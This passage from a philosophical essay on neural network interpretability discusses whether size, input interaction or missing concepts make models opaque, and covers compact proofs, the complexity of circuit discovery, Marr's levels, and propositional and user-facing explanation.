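An input of 10 is below both thresholds and comes out as 10. An input of 20 passes only the second and comes out as 4 × 20 + 3 = 83. An input of 40 passes both, so the first step gives 124 and the second gives 499. The result is $x$ for inputs up to 15, $4x+3$ for inputs above 15 and up to 30, and $4(3x+4)+3 = 12x+19$ for inputs above 30. (Unlike a real ReLU, these steps jump at their thresholds, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Anyone can follow two steps. A chain of a hundred would defeat most people, but Søgaard would attribute that to the chain's length, which is a form of size.

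Incremental learning has a different effect, since it can make even a tiny model training-opaque. A network with just two weights is training-opaque because the order of its training examples matters. Even a huge naive Bayes model is not, because each entry is a frequency that anyone can recompute from the data in any order. Some incremental algorithms also avoid the problem because they provably build the same decision tree whatever order the examples come in. But a network's training history makes no difference to how the finished network works. A network's random starting weights could, by extraordinary chance, match those of a trained network, and the two would then be equally easy or hard to understand.

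Søgaard concludes that size is enough to make a model inference-opaque and that order-sensitive training is enough to make it training-opaque. He admits he has not proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity, but offers the "bold empirical hypothesis" that no small model is inference-opaque.

### Whether size is all that matters

Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, thinks neural networks are opaque in a different way from other large models. He calls a model fathomable if a person can take in all of it at once and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A model is intelligible if people can inspect it, even if they can't take it in all at once. A short linear formula is fathomable, and one with thousands of terms is only intelligible. Deep networks are neither, and are only "tractable", meaning that their operations are exactly defined, as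 in every other computer program.

Zerilli defines intelligibility in terms of linearity. Søgaard's counterexample is a small naive Bayes model with an added rule that prints "confident" if the probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2, and "not confident" otherwise. The rule is nonlinear, so the combined model is unintelligible by Zerilli's definition, although anyone can understand it. This is a good objection to the definition, but Zerilli does not apply the definition consistently, since he counts nonlinear models such as random forests and boosted decision trees as intelligible.

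His remarks about networks suggest that a better criterion is whether the inputs interact. Even in a linear model with a million terms, we can say exactly how much the output changes when any one input rises by one, whatever the other inputs are. In Søgaard's example of coloured shapes, however, being red counts towards a "1" if the object is a cylinder and against it if the object is a box. The number of combinations to learn grows from four with two yes-or-no properties to 1,048,576 with twenty.

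Because Søgaard's test adds one property at a time, it cannot detect that size does more harm when the parts interact. He considers the objection that opacity comes from several properties together. He replies that other large models with hidden variables and incremental training, such as online random forests, usually count as transparent, and that he has found no example of a small opaque model. Neither reply shows that two models of the same size are equally opaque when the inputs interact in only one of them. If size were the whole problem, researchers could only make models smaller or describe them more briefly, but if interaction is part of it, they could also make progress by finding parts of a large model that work more or less independently.

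Florian Boge, a philosopher of science, sees a further problem that he thinks is special to deep learning. He distinguishes how a network learns from what it has learned. How it learns is opaque because the computation is so complicated, which is also true of large computer simulations. What it has learned from the data can also be unclear, because people give meanings only to the network's inputs and outputs. People who write a simulation, by contrast, start with concepts of the thing they are simulating. In the equation for a bouncing spring, for example, one symbol stands for the friction and another for the frequency.

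Boge's main example comes from particle physics. In 2014 Pierre Baldi and colleagues trained a network to recognise the traces of new particles in simulated data. It did well with only basic measurements, such as momentum, while rival methods did much worse unless they were also given quantities that physicists had derived from those measurements. The network had evidently found something equivalent by itself. In 2018 Chang and colleagues devised a way to find out which quantities such a network uses. They reweighted the data so that one chosen quantity no longer carried any information, and measured how much worse the network did. For one hypothetical particle, removing the information about mass was enough to ruin its performance. For another, they also had to remove a quantity related to the angles at which particles fly apart. They learned this without interpreting any of the network's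 weights, which is why Boge considers the two kinds of opacity independent.

Opacity about what was learned seems to be a separate problem from size, though Søgaard doubts that it is unique to deep networks, and he may be right. Suppose physicists reduced the network to one short formula containing a combination of measurements that physics had no name for. They could calculate its answers by hand and still not know what it was detecting. They would need a new concept, which an even shorter formula would not provide. Boge expects this to happen mostly in exploratory research, where scientists do not yet know what there is to find.

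Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, supports Boge on the meaning of a network's internal numbers. In a simple statistical model, nearly every variable corresponds to something measured. Duede finds no good reason to believe that the units and weights of deep networks generally correspond to parts of the world in this way. He compares the networks to a simplified, grid-based model of fluids that physicists have used to study flow, although real fluids have no grid. His conclusion is about what the evidence justified in general, so it allows for exceptions such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

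### The price of a short explanation

If a model is too large to grasp, the natural remedy is to describe it more briefly. Søgaard compares this to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*. A one-page summary leaves out a great deal, and a half-page summary leaves out more. An explanation of a model likewise has to be short enough to understand but still faithful, in the sense of matching what the model actually computes. Søgaard treats this as a problem of minimising a weighted sum. For a model $M$, we look for the explanation $E$ with the lowest value of

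$$\text{discrepancy}(E, M) + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(E),$$

where $\lambda$ expresses how much we care about brevity. Researchers can delete 19 out of every 20 weights in some networks with little loss of performance, but a network that began with a million weights still has 50,000 left. At the other extreme, a "saliency map" gives each word or pixel of the input a single score for its importance. It is easy to read, but the existing methods for making such maps are unreliable.

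In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues found a way to measure both sides of this trade-off. They trained 151 very small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. Each has one layer, one attention head, no feed-forward block and 8,320 weights. On average, the models are right 99.92 per cent of the time.

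The team worked out how the models do it. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and the head copies what it attends to. If the two largest numbers are 31 and 30, for example, 31 gets roughly three quarters of the attention, and the model outputs 31.

To test this explanation, the team used it to prove that the models are accurate. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible inputs, without using the explanation. A shorter one uses the fact that a head's output is a weighted average. This means that if the model is right on certain sequences with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the mixed sequences built from them, which leaves far fewer cases to check. Even shorter proofs replace parts of the calculation with the explanation's simple description of what those parts do. These proofs must assume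 the worst case for anything the explanation leaves out, so an explanation that misses something important leads to a weak guarantee, however plausible it sounds.

| Proof | Operations needed | Average accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 141 trillion) | 99.9% |
| Treat attention and copying as separate parts | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% |
| Also simplify the parts | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% |
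| The same, but without separating averages from variations | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 34.9% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first and loses less than five percentage points. The last two are about the same length, but the better one uses the fact that some quantities in the model hardly vary. Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tended to require more understanding of the model. They also found that, among proofs of similar length, guarantees were tighter for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

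Later work extends the method to other small networks. Researchers had already explained most of how networks add numbers on a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2, but had treated the feed-forward part as a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains that part as a way of approximating an integral and supports this with a formal proof. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so a network has 14,400 possible inputs. Two earlier teams had explained such networks in different ways, but neither explanation led to a useful guarantee. The new explanation produced a guarantee three times faster than trying every input, and for 45 per cent of the networks it guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy. *Evaluating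 Explanations* (2025) uses compact proofs to score an explanation's accuracy and simplicity together.

These results count against the hypothesis that no small model is opaque. The networks of Wu and colleagues have a single hidden layer, yet two competent teams disagreed about how they work. Søgaard could correctly reply that even a few thousand weights are too many to hold in mind. But if "small" means small enough for a person to take in, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition.

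Nobody knows whether compact proofs will work for large language models. Even GPT-2 has too many possible inputs to try them all, since the number of full-length inputs has more than 4,800 digits. A proof also needs a definition of a good answer, which is easy to give when the task is to find the largest of four numbers but hard when it is to answer a question about grief.

### Whether a short explanation has to exist

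The most worrying result in Gross and colleagues came from simplifying four of the model's matrices separately. Each simplification introduced a small error, but nobody knew how the errors would combine, so the team had to assume the worst case in its proof. The resulting estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. The errors don't build up this way in the real model. The team suspects that for many networks, there is no short explanation of why that people could understand.

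David Marr raised a similar possibility in 1977. He thought that some phenomena depend on many processes acting at once, "whose interaction is its own simplest description" (quoted by Zerilli). Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no faster way to find its result than to run it step by step. If trained models were irreducible, any account of how a model reaches its answers that was shorter than the forward pass would be wrong about some of them.

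This would be a stricter limit than the one Søgaard describes, because it would apply even to a creature with a much better memory than ours.

For trained language models, irreducibility is only a conjecture, and some evidence counts against its strongest form. Networks that work nearly as well without 95 per cent of their weights are clearly not their own shortest approximate description. The models that pick the largest number also have a short explanation that covers most of their behaviour. More plausibly, a model is partly irreducible, and people can describe some of its procedures briefly but not the rest. Similarly, physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following any of its molecules, but they can't calculate the path of one molecule that way. The difficulty would be to find out which of a language model's abilities can be summarised as the pressure can.

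### How hard it is to find a small circuit

Even if a short explanation of a model exists, it may be hard to find. Many researchers look for a circuit, a small part of a network that carries out a task. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, proved that several versions of this search are very hard for computers as well as people. Their theorems are about multi-layer perceptrons, networks made only of layers like those in a transformer's feed-forward blocks.

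In the basic version of the problem, we have a network, one input and a maximum size, and must find a set of neurons within that size that gives the same output as the whole network when all other neurons are removed. A network of 100 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, or about 10³⁰, which is too many to try. Adolfi and colleagues show that this problem is NP-complete, like many scheduling and packing puzzles, so nobody knows a method that is both fast and always right. Using a network with few layers does not help. Under standard assumptions, they also rule out fast methods that guarantee a set close to the smallest possible size, and fast methods that find the answer with high probability.

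When the input is fixed, researchers can easily check a proposed circuit by running it once. One run is no longer enough if the circuit has to match the network on every possible input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that this version of the problem belongs to a class that computer scientists believe is even harder. They think this partly explains why researchers sometimes find circuits that match a model on the test examples but fail on others.

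Some more modest searches are quick, such as finding neurons that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another. Another quick search finds a working circuit with at least one essential neuron. Researchers can do this by removing neurons from the network one by one until the output changes. The neurons that remained just before the last removal form the circuit, and the last neuron removed is essential to it. For 100 neurons, this takes at most 100 steps. The circuit may contain many useless neurons, but researchers can still use it to choose where to intervene. A popular automatic method from 2023 works in much the same way, which may be why it often finds something interesting but not the smallest circuit.

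These theorems do not show that language models are impossible to explain. An NP-hard problem has some hard cases, but the cases that come up in practice may be easy. Programs for logic puzzles can solve many large practical cases, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Researchers could translate the search for a circuit on a single input into such a puzzle. Training might also produce networks with a convenient structure, and an explanation does not have to use the smallest possible circuit.

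Adolfi and colleagues say their results "should not paralyze efforts" to interpret networks. But they say the experiments so far count against the hope that trained networks are easy cases, since current methods often disagree or find circuits that are not faithful. Transformers contain multi-layer perceptrons, so the results also bear on searches for circuits among a transformer's individual neurons. Researchers continue to work on methods with firmer guarantees, for example for automated circuit discovery in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026).

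### Relying on a model that nobody understands

Some philosophers would accept that models are too large to grasp but deny that this matters much. We trust our eyes without knowing how the retina works. In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) applies this idea to algorithms by extending computational reliabilism, which he and Nico Formanek developed for computer simulations in 2018. On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable system produced it. A system is reliable if its outputs are true, or scientifically valid, most of the time. Evidence of reliability can include technical tests, the skills of the people who built the system, and the standards of their research field.

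Durán does not think a good test score is enough to make a system reliable. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on more than 1,850 identity photos to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a standard measure, which means that it correctly ranks a random pair of photos, one from each group, about 95 per cent of the time. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48 per cent, as expected if the first result was not a fluke. Durán still considers the system unreliable. He points out that developers can raise accuracy by choosing the data and settings carefully, and that the ancient model in which the planets circle the Earth also made accurate predictions.

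This verdict on the face classifier is right, but it makes reliabilism harder to apply to a language model. If accuracy on tests is not enough, we need other grounds for thinking that the model will be right about the next question. For a weather simulation, those grounds include the physics built into it, but nobody built a theory of law or medicine into a language model.

Reliability also differs from understanding. Durán asks when we may believe an output, and we could be fully justified in believing a model's answers without being able to explain how it produces them. Scientists may want more than correct answers. *Digging deeper with deep learning?* describes the worry that people cannot use a model they don't understand to understand anything else. It also reports the philosopher Emily Sullivan's reply that a model need not be simple or transparent for scientists to learn about the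 world from it.

A more practical objection is that a reliable system's track record lets us estimate how often it will fail but not work out how to prevent the next failure. *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, a June blog post by Schliesser (2026), describes this problem without mentioning reliabilism. When an aeroplane crashes, investigators use the flight recorder and the wreckage to work backwards to the cause, and engineers then change the design. If a language model contributes to a disaster, investigators may be able to show that its output was to blame but not what inside the model led to that output.

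Language models have what Creel calls run transparency, since anyone who has the weights and has kept the prompt and the random choices can reproduce the whole calculation. Schliesser's further claim that they have no equivalent of a flight recorder is therefore not quite right. Investigators can't yet read most of that record, though, so the objection would lose force if interpretability research succeeded.

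Defenders of reliabilism can point out that we depend on human experts in the same way. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran made this comparison in the comments on the post, and Schliesser agreed. Another commenter, D. S. Battistoli, replied that a government can at least send an auditor to find out why its officials did something. A third commenter suggested investigating a model's odd behavior by giving it more test questions. This is a sensible way to learn from a failure without understanding how the model works internally, but it depends on the model staying the same. A commenter who works in operations research noted that companies can change their language models, and the software around them, without warning users. Old test results may no longer apply after such a change.

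## The view that the gap is about what counts as an explanation

Some philosophers and scientists think the real difficulty is that people already have a complete description of a trained model but have not agreed on what an explanation has to add to it. Someone could memorise every weight in GPT-2 small, for example, and still not know whether reciting them explained anything. Distinguishing the two meanings of "algorithm" removes part of the difficulty, and the rest depends on what people want an explanation to do.

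### Marr's cash register

David Marr explained his three levels of analysis with a cash register. The computational level is about what problem the machine solves and why that is the right problem. A cash register adds prices because addition follows the rules shoppers expect of a bill. The total doesn't depend on the order in which items are scanned, a refund cancels a purchase, and a free item adds nothing, whereas multiplying by its price would make the whole bill zero.

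The algorithmic level is about how the machine represents numbers and what steps it takes with them. The University of Edinburgh's *Marr's Levels of Analysis*, a page of course notes, describes Marr's procedure of adding the last digits first and carrying if the sum exceeds 9. For 47 + 38, the register adds 7 and 8 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds it to 4 and 3 to get 8, for a total of 85. A register that stored numbers in binary would reach the same total by different steps. The implementation level is about the physical parts, such as wires and transistors.

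Knowing one level may tell us little about the others. In *Vision*, Marr (1982) discusses a filter that picks out changes of brightness in an image. He gives its formula, then describes a silicon chip that computes it and a piece of the retina that he believed did roughly the same job. Nobody could work out the wiring of the retina from the formula. Marr thought that what a system computes is largely a separate question from how it does so, though he did not think the levels were completely independent.

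### Two meanings of "algorithm"

Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, apply Marr's scheme to chatbots. They start at the computational level with the training objective, next-token prediction, which people specified. The artificial neurons and the weights between them are at the implementation level. The algorithmic level is harder to describe because a language model's algorithms are "not pre-defined"; the model acquires them in training.

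Phuong and Hutter wrote out the algorithms of a transformer in full, and a forward pass is an algorithm in the ordinary sense of a finite list of exact steps. But the model runs the same list whether it is adding two numbers, choosing a verb or suggesting a recipe, so the list alone cannot explain how it adds.

Suppose a model correctly completes "47 + 38 =". It may have carried the 1, memorised the answer, or changed the sum to 50 + 35. All three procedures could run on the same architecture with different weights, and they would tend to produce different mistakes. A model that carries might slip on sums with many carries, while one that relies on memory would do worse on sums that rarely appear in print. Ku and colleagues point out that psychologists have long used patterns of error to work out how people think, and that researchers can do the same with models.

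| Level | Cash register | Language model completing "47 + 38 =" | Do people know it from the design? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational | Add the prices | Predict the next token, or add | Partly |
| Algorithmic | Add the last digits and carry | Whatever procedure training produced | No |
| Implementation | Wires and transistors | Matrix multiplications with the trained weights, run on chips | Yes |

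*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) puts a network's matrix multiplications at the implementation level of Marr's scheme, together with the chips that carry them out. An older version of the scheme, from *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976), arguably suits transformers better. It had four levels, including one for the mechanisms an algorithm uses and another for the hardware that realises them, so the attention formula would be a mechanism and the chip would be hardware. Under either version, someone can know every formula and every weight without knowing the learned procedure.

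This removes the apparent paradox, because engineers can easily know the written program without knowing the learned procedure. When Keller and Eisenmann say that engineers seem to know all three levels, they must be counting the written program as the algorithm.

Researchers disagree about how well the computational level is understood. Ku and colleagues treat it as the one level people understand well, because people chose the objective. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think interpretability researchers still have to explain it. The training objective does predict some of a model's mistakes, so it is a sensible place to start. But the objective is the same for every sentence, and it doesn't settle whether a model completing "47 + 38 =" is doing arithmetic or imitating a textbook. Post-training then adds other objectives. Researchers would have to decide what makes one description of the problem the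 right one, since Marr's levels don't include a criterion for this.

### Whether an explanation has to be short

The levels also don't tell us how much detail to include at the algorithmic level. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019), Lillicrap and Kording think that an explanation has to be compact. Students can learn what every line does in the short program behind an image-recognition network, but Lillicrap and Kording know nobody who feels they grasp how the trained network tells a cat from a dog. Neuroscientists had already asked, in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience* (2015), what it would mean to understand artificial networks for which researchers know every connection, the learning rule and the whole training history.

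Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found such a list for Go, although people have long written instruction books for it. Any short list of rules for Go leaves out many others that would improve a player's game.

Lillicrap and Kording expect networks with wide knowledge to resemble networks that play Go, because much of our knowledge about the world doesn't follow from any rule. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, are often carried by clowns, and are red in a famous song. A description short enough to understand would have to leave out most such facts, so it would not work as well as the network. They distrust the comparison with a gas for the same reason. A gas is easy to summarise because its atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their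 past, whereas a brain cell may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

They recommend that researchers concentrate on what they can describe briefly: the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. By this different standard of explanation, people already understand transformers fairly well. The standard suits engineers, because someone who knows the recipe can vary it and build a better network. But people can improve a recipe without knowing why it works. Bakers made good bread and improved their recipes for thousands of years before anyone knew that a living organism makes the dough rise.

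Lillicrap and Kording also say that if people understood trained networks better, they would have a language in which they could write a strong Go player directly, without training it. The curve detectors set by hand in InceptionV1 are a small success of this kind.

Their argument from balloons is weaker than it appears, because it doesn't distinguish the information a network stores from how the network uses it. No summary of a phone book contains all the numbers, but one sentence can explain how to look up a number. Likewise, a language model might store millions of facts that nobody can compress, but retrieve most of them by a few procedures that people can describe.

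Training can produce short procedures. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which a network seems for a long time only to memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to get new ones right too. By several measures, the network usually becomes simpler as this happens. The best-known cases are small networks that learn arithmetic, and nobody knows how much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from procedures like these. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand large trained networks, that someone may prove this impossible, or that only a superhuman AI will manage it.

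### The bet that people can understand what a model has learned

Most interpretability researchers work as if a description that people can understand exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi try to state exactly what this assumption is. They call interpretability a "strange science" because it uses experiments to study something as exactly defined as an object in mathematics. They define *mechanistic* interpretability by four conditions on its explanations:

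- An explanation is model-level if it is about the neural network itself and not about the product around it, which may include a search engine or several models.
- It is ontic if it refers to things that are really in the network. A useful fiction is not enough.
- It is causal-mechanistic if it follows the process from input to output without gaps.
- It is falsifiable if some result could show it to be wrong.

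They also require explanations to be faithful at every stage. An explanation of a model is explanatorily faithful, for a given range of inputs, to the extent that the intermediate states it predicts at each layer closely match the model's actual activations. Predicting the output correctly is only "behavioural" faithfulness. If a model adds 47 and 38 by computing 50 + 35, an explanation in which it carries the 1 predicts the right answer but describes the wrong procedure.

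This standard is much clearer than most, but researchers still have to decide how close a match is close enough and how to measure it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree, and say that the answer depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who has to guarantee that a critical system is safe needs more precision than one who wants to monitor or steer a model. Researchers also rely on theory earlier than they may notice. For example, a sparse autoencoder redescribes a model's activity as a combination of a few active features out of a very large number. Anyone who uses one has already assumed that the model's features are rarely active and that they combine by addition.

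Some researchers deny that a good explanation has to be about a model's internal workings. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, defend experiments that vary only the prompt. Such experiments have shown that adding "let's think step by step" to a maths problem makes models more accurate. Anyone can test that claim, and it isn't about neurons. Holtzman and Tan argue that researchers have used prompting to discover abilities nobody knew to look for, whereas interpretability has mostly confirmed ideas they already had. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition of mechanistic explanation excludes regularities of this kind, however well tested. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that other kinds of research are useful, so the two pairs could agree on every result and still disagree about which results explain a model.

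Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the assumption behind mechanistic interpretability the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong form, humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, provided that the intelligence has knowledge that could serve as an explanation and belongs to a suitable "explanatory complexity class". The weak form covers only most of the important behaviour. The principle allows people as much time as they need, as well as notes, tools and good teaching.

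To say what would make the principle false, Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare two sets of concepts, $C_M$ for those the machine uses and $C_H$ for those the human has. The concepts in $C_M$ but not in $C_H$ are no threat in themselves, because people can learn new ones. Physicists who found an unnamed quantity inside Boge's particle-detecting network could define it and give it a name. The threat comes from "alien concepts", which matter to the machine's computation and which no explanation could make clear to a human:

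$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

One important alien concept would refute the strong principle. If most of a model's important behaviour depended on alien concepts, the weak principle would be false too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say mechanistic interpretability would then have little chance of success.

They offer no argument that the principle is true and invite others to prove or refute it. Refuting it would be hard, because a concept that nobody has managed to translate may still be translatable. For example, a physicist in 1700 would not have understood entropy, which students now learn in a term.

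The principle would also be hard to prove. Ayonrinde and Jaburi model it on the fact that any general-purpose computer can imitate any other, and hope that some minds are universal explainers in a similar way. But a person can imitate a computation step by step with a pencil without understanding it. They have also not yet defined an explanatory complexity class. The weak principle could become testable sooner, since researchers can measure how much of a model's behaviour their explanations predict. If that share stayed low after decades of serious effort, it would be good evidence against optimism.

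### Explaining a model by its beliefs and goals

Even an account that is faithful at every layer might leave out what people most want to know. When we ask why someone took an umbrella, we expect to hear that she thought it would rain and wanted to stay dry. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, wants explanations of this kind for AI systems. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states "propositional attitudes" because each is an attitude to a proposition, such as "it will rain".

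Chalmers argues that finding which concepts are active inside a model is not enough, because "kill" and "humans" could both be active whether the model represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the whole proposition is not enough either. A model that represents the proposition that banks often refuse loans to some group may believe it or may have it as a goal.

His long-term aim is "thought logging", a system that would take in all the computational facts about a model and list its attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then a judgement that moving the queen to f8 gives an 80 per cent chance of winning, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move.

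Chalmers takes the problem from the philosopher David Lewis, who in 1974 imagined that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system. Lewis asked how we could work out from this knowledge what Karl believes, desires and means. For a transformer, nearly all of the equivalent knowledge is available.

Answering Lewis's question requires a theory of what makes an internal state a belief or a goal, and what makes it about one thing rather than another. Philosophers call such a theory a psychosemantics, and Chalmers says that nobody is close to a complete one. Existing theories rely mostly on information and use. Under the information approach, a unit in a network represents cats if it is active when there are cats in the input. Under the use approach, it represents cats if activating it makes the model talk about cats. Information works well for perception but less well for concepts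 such as democracy, and use often leaves several interpretations open, so many theories combine the two.

In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found patterns of activity in it that indicated which squares held black or white tiles. When they changed the pattern for one square from black to white, the network's moves fit a board with a white tile there. By almost any theory of representation, this network represents the board.

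A harder case comes from 2022, when Meng and colleagues edited GPT-J, an open language model, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model also produced advice to fly to Rome to see the tower. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Running more prompts would not tell us whether the model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, because we have not decided how consistent a system has to be to count as believing something. People also fail to draw obvious conclusions from what they believe, so perfect consistency would be too strict a requirement.

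Many would object that a language model has no mind and so no beliefs. Chalmers avoids this objection by using the terms loosely enough that even a thermostat, which has no mind, can represent that the room is at 60 degrees and have the goal of reaching 70. Researchers can certainly make progress with "generalised" attitudes like these, but we learn less about a model from being told that it has a goal when having one requires so little.

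A complete record of the model may also leave out what its states are about. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet with a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. When its inhabitants say "water", they mean their liquid, not ours, even if nothing inside their heads reveals the difference. If Putnam is right and the same goes for AI systems, what a model's states are about depends partly on its surroundings, which a file of weights doesn't contain. Chalmers replies that interpreters could take the surroundings into account, or settle for the part of a belief that depends only on what is inside the system.

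He allows that we can often predict a model better from an account of its algorithm than from its beliefs and goals. But such an account may be too complicated to follow, and it may miss what different computations have in common. For example, two chess programs with completely different code might both move the queen because that is the way to win.

### Why this is not the gap in the philosophy of consciousness

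Philosophers already use "explanatory gap" for a problem about experience, which is easy to confuse with this one. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, introduces his gap by comparing heat with pain. Before physicists discovered that heat is the motion of molecules, people thought of it as whatever makes mercury expand, some gases rise and skin feel warm. Levine argues that once we see how moving molecules do these things, there is nothing more about heat to understand.

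Suppose that pain is the firing of certain nerve cells called C-fibres. This could explain how an injury makes us pull a hand away and avoid the same danger in future. It would not explain why pain feels the way it does, or why C-fibres could not fire without that feeling. Levine argues that even a complete account of what pain does would leave these questions open, but he does not conclude that pain is something beyond the physical.

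Questions about how a transformer adds numbers or picks the right verb are about what it does, so in Levine's terms they are like the question about heat. If researchers discovered the whole procedure by which a model chooses "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", they would have fully explained the choice, whether or not the model feels anything. Beliefs and goals are less clear, but Chalmers thinks the gap is much wider for consciousness, and that there may be none for attitudes defined by what they do.

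The two problems do share a difficulty. Levine admits that he has no general account of what makes a phenomenon intelligible, or of when it is reasonable to stop asking for more. Physicists cannot derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, for example, and he is content to treat it as a brute fact. Researchers who study transformers must also decide when to stop. If they ask why one attention head and not its neighbour handles plural nouns, the answer may be the random weights that the model started with. Most people would accept this as a brute fact, but not as the reason the model handles plurals at all.

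### Explanations that people can use

Chalmers, Ayonrinde and Jaburi all expect to learn a great deal from a model's internal workings. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) argue that those workings are the wrong place to look for explanations people can use. They have in mind someone who relies on a chatbot at work and has to decide whether to accept its answer. They consider a system explainable if it gives such people something dependable to check, question and change.

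They illustrate this with a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. In one version the clinic uses a score, with each term equal to 1 if true and 0 if false:

$$s = \text{abnormal ECG} + \text{raised troponin} + 0.5\,(\text{over 65}) - \text{clear non-cardiac cause}$$

A patient qualifies to see the specialist with a score of 2 or more. A nurse enters an abnormal heart trace (ECG) for a patient over 65, which gives a score of 1.5, so the patient waits. A blood test then shows raised troponin, a sign of heart damage, and the patient is referred because the score rises to 2.5. Any member of staff can see that the troponin result changed the decision. In the other version, a chatbot recommends the specialist and gives sensible reasons. When a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result were different, it replies that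 this depends on the overall picture, so the staff have no rule to check its recommendation against.

Pafla and colleagues see two obstacles to solving this by looking inside the model, one of which is practical. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published graphs of the steps a model takes to reach an answer. They got interpretable graphs for only about 35 per cent of prompts and had to sort features into meaningful groups by hand.

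Pafla and colleagues call the other obstacle ontological, meaning that it concerns which things we take to exist. Researchers need categories to describe a network, and they supply those categories themselves. If a team labels a group of features "Texas", for instance, the label comes from the team. Researchers may build their categories into the description and then mistake them for a discovery, which the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls an "inscription error".

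This danger is real, but researchers can reduce it by altering the group of features and checking whether the model's answers about Texas change while its answers about other states stay the same. This test can show that a label is wrong, though it can't prove that "Texas" is the only suitable one.

Pafla and colleagues also argue that what needs explaining arises from what people do together. In another of their examples, a screen at a clinic starts calling patients out of turn, and the queue breaks down. An AI assistant displays reasons such as "higher risk", but these satisfy nobody. Then a clerk announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that ticket number 10 will follow. People sit down again. The clerk told them what they needed to know without revealing anything about the assistant's internal state.

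The example works well for the patients, but an engineer who suspects that the assistant misjudged someone's risk would need a different explanation. The clinic's score also weakens the claim that explanations should not focus on internal workings. The staff can use the score because they can see all of its workings, which are few and expressed in the clinic's own terms. This suggests that an explanation of a model's internals would also be useful if it were that simple.

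Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to everyday use of chatbots that lack such controls, and accept that interpretability can help experts find and fix faults. With those limits, they are right that an explanation can be faithful and still useless to a nurse, but this doesn't mean that nobody can explain why the model gave its answer.

### Settling the standard along the way

An empiricist can accept nearly all of this and still think scientists can make progress before philosophers settle the standard. Biologists made progress on genes before they agreed on what a gene was. Wilhelm Johannsen introduced the word in 1909 and deliberately left its nature open. Four years later Alfred Sturtevant mapped the order of several genes on a fruit-fly chromosome, decades before anyone knew that genes are made of DNA. Biologists later found that genes can overlap and that one gene can produce several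 proteins, which complicated the idea further. They still define the word differently for different purposes, and this seldom stops them from working.

Interpretability may be at a similar stage. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn for a science with many results but no agreed framework. Holtzman and Tan quote a 2020 paper in which Chris Olah and colleagues ask researchers to make falsifiable claims about neural networks. On this view, researchers should go ahead with experiments and improve their standards as results come in.

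The comparison with genetics is encouraging, but geneticists had an advantage. They could cross two flies, count the offspring of each type, and agree on how to interpret the counts, even while they disagreed about what a gene was. The nearest equivalent for language models is to change something inside the model and check whether its output changes as the explanation predicts. This test may well be enough for researchers to agree on questions about procedures, such as how a model adds.

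Belief is a less promising case. Philosophers have worked on psychosemantics for decades and still have several competing theories. But several precise concepts might eventually replace the vague concept of belief, as happened with "gene". Chalmers thinks there are several notions of belief and that arguments over which is the real one are partly about words. Nurses and engineers may never agree on a single standard for explanations, but they don't need to, because they want explanations for different purposes.

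The empiricist's reply would be weaker if two different explanations of the same network could pass every test that researchers accept. Researchers could not choose between them by running more tests of the same kind, so they would need another reason to prefer one or have to accept both.

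## The view that the known design already shows what a model can do

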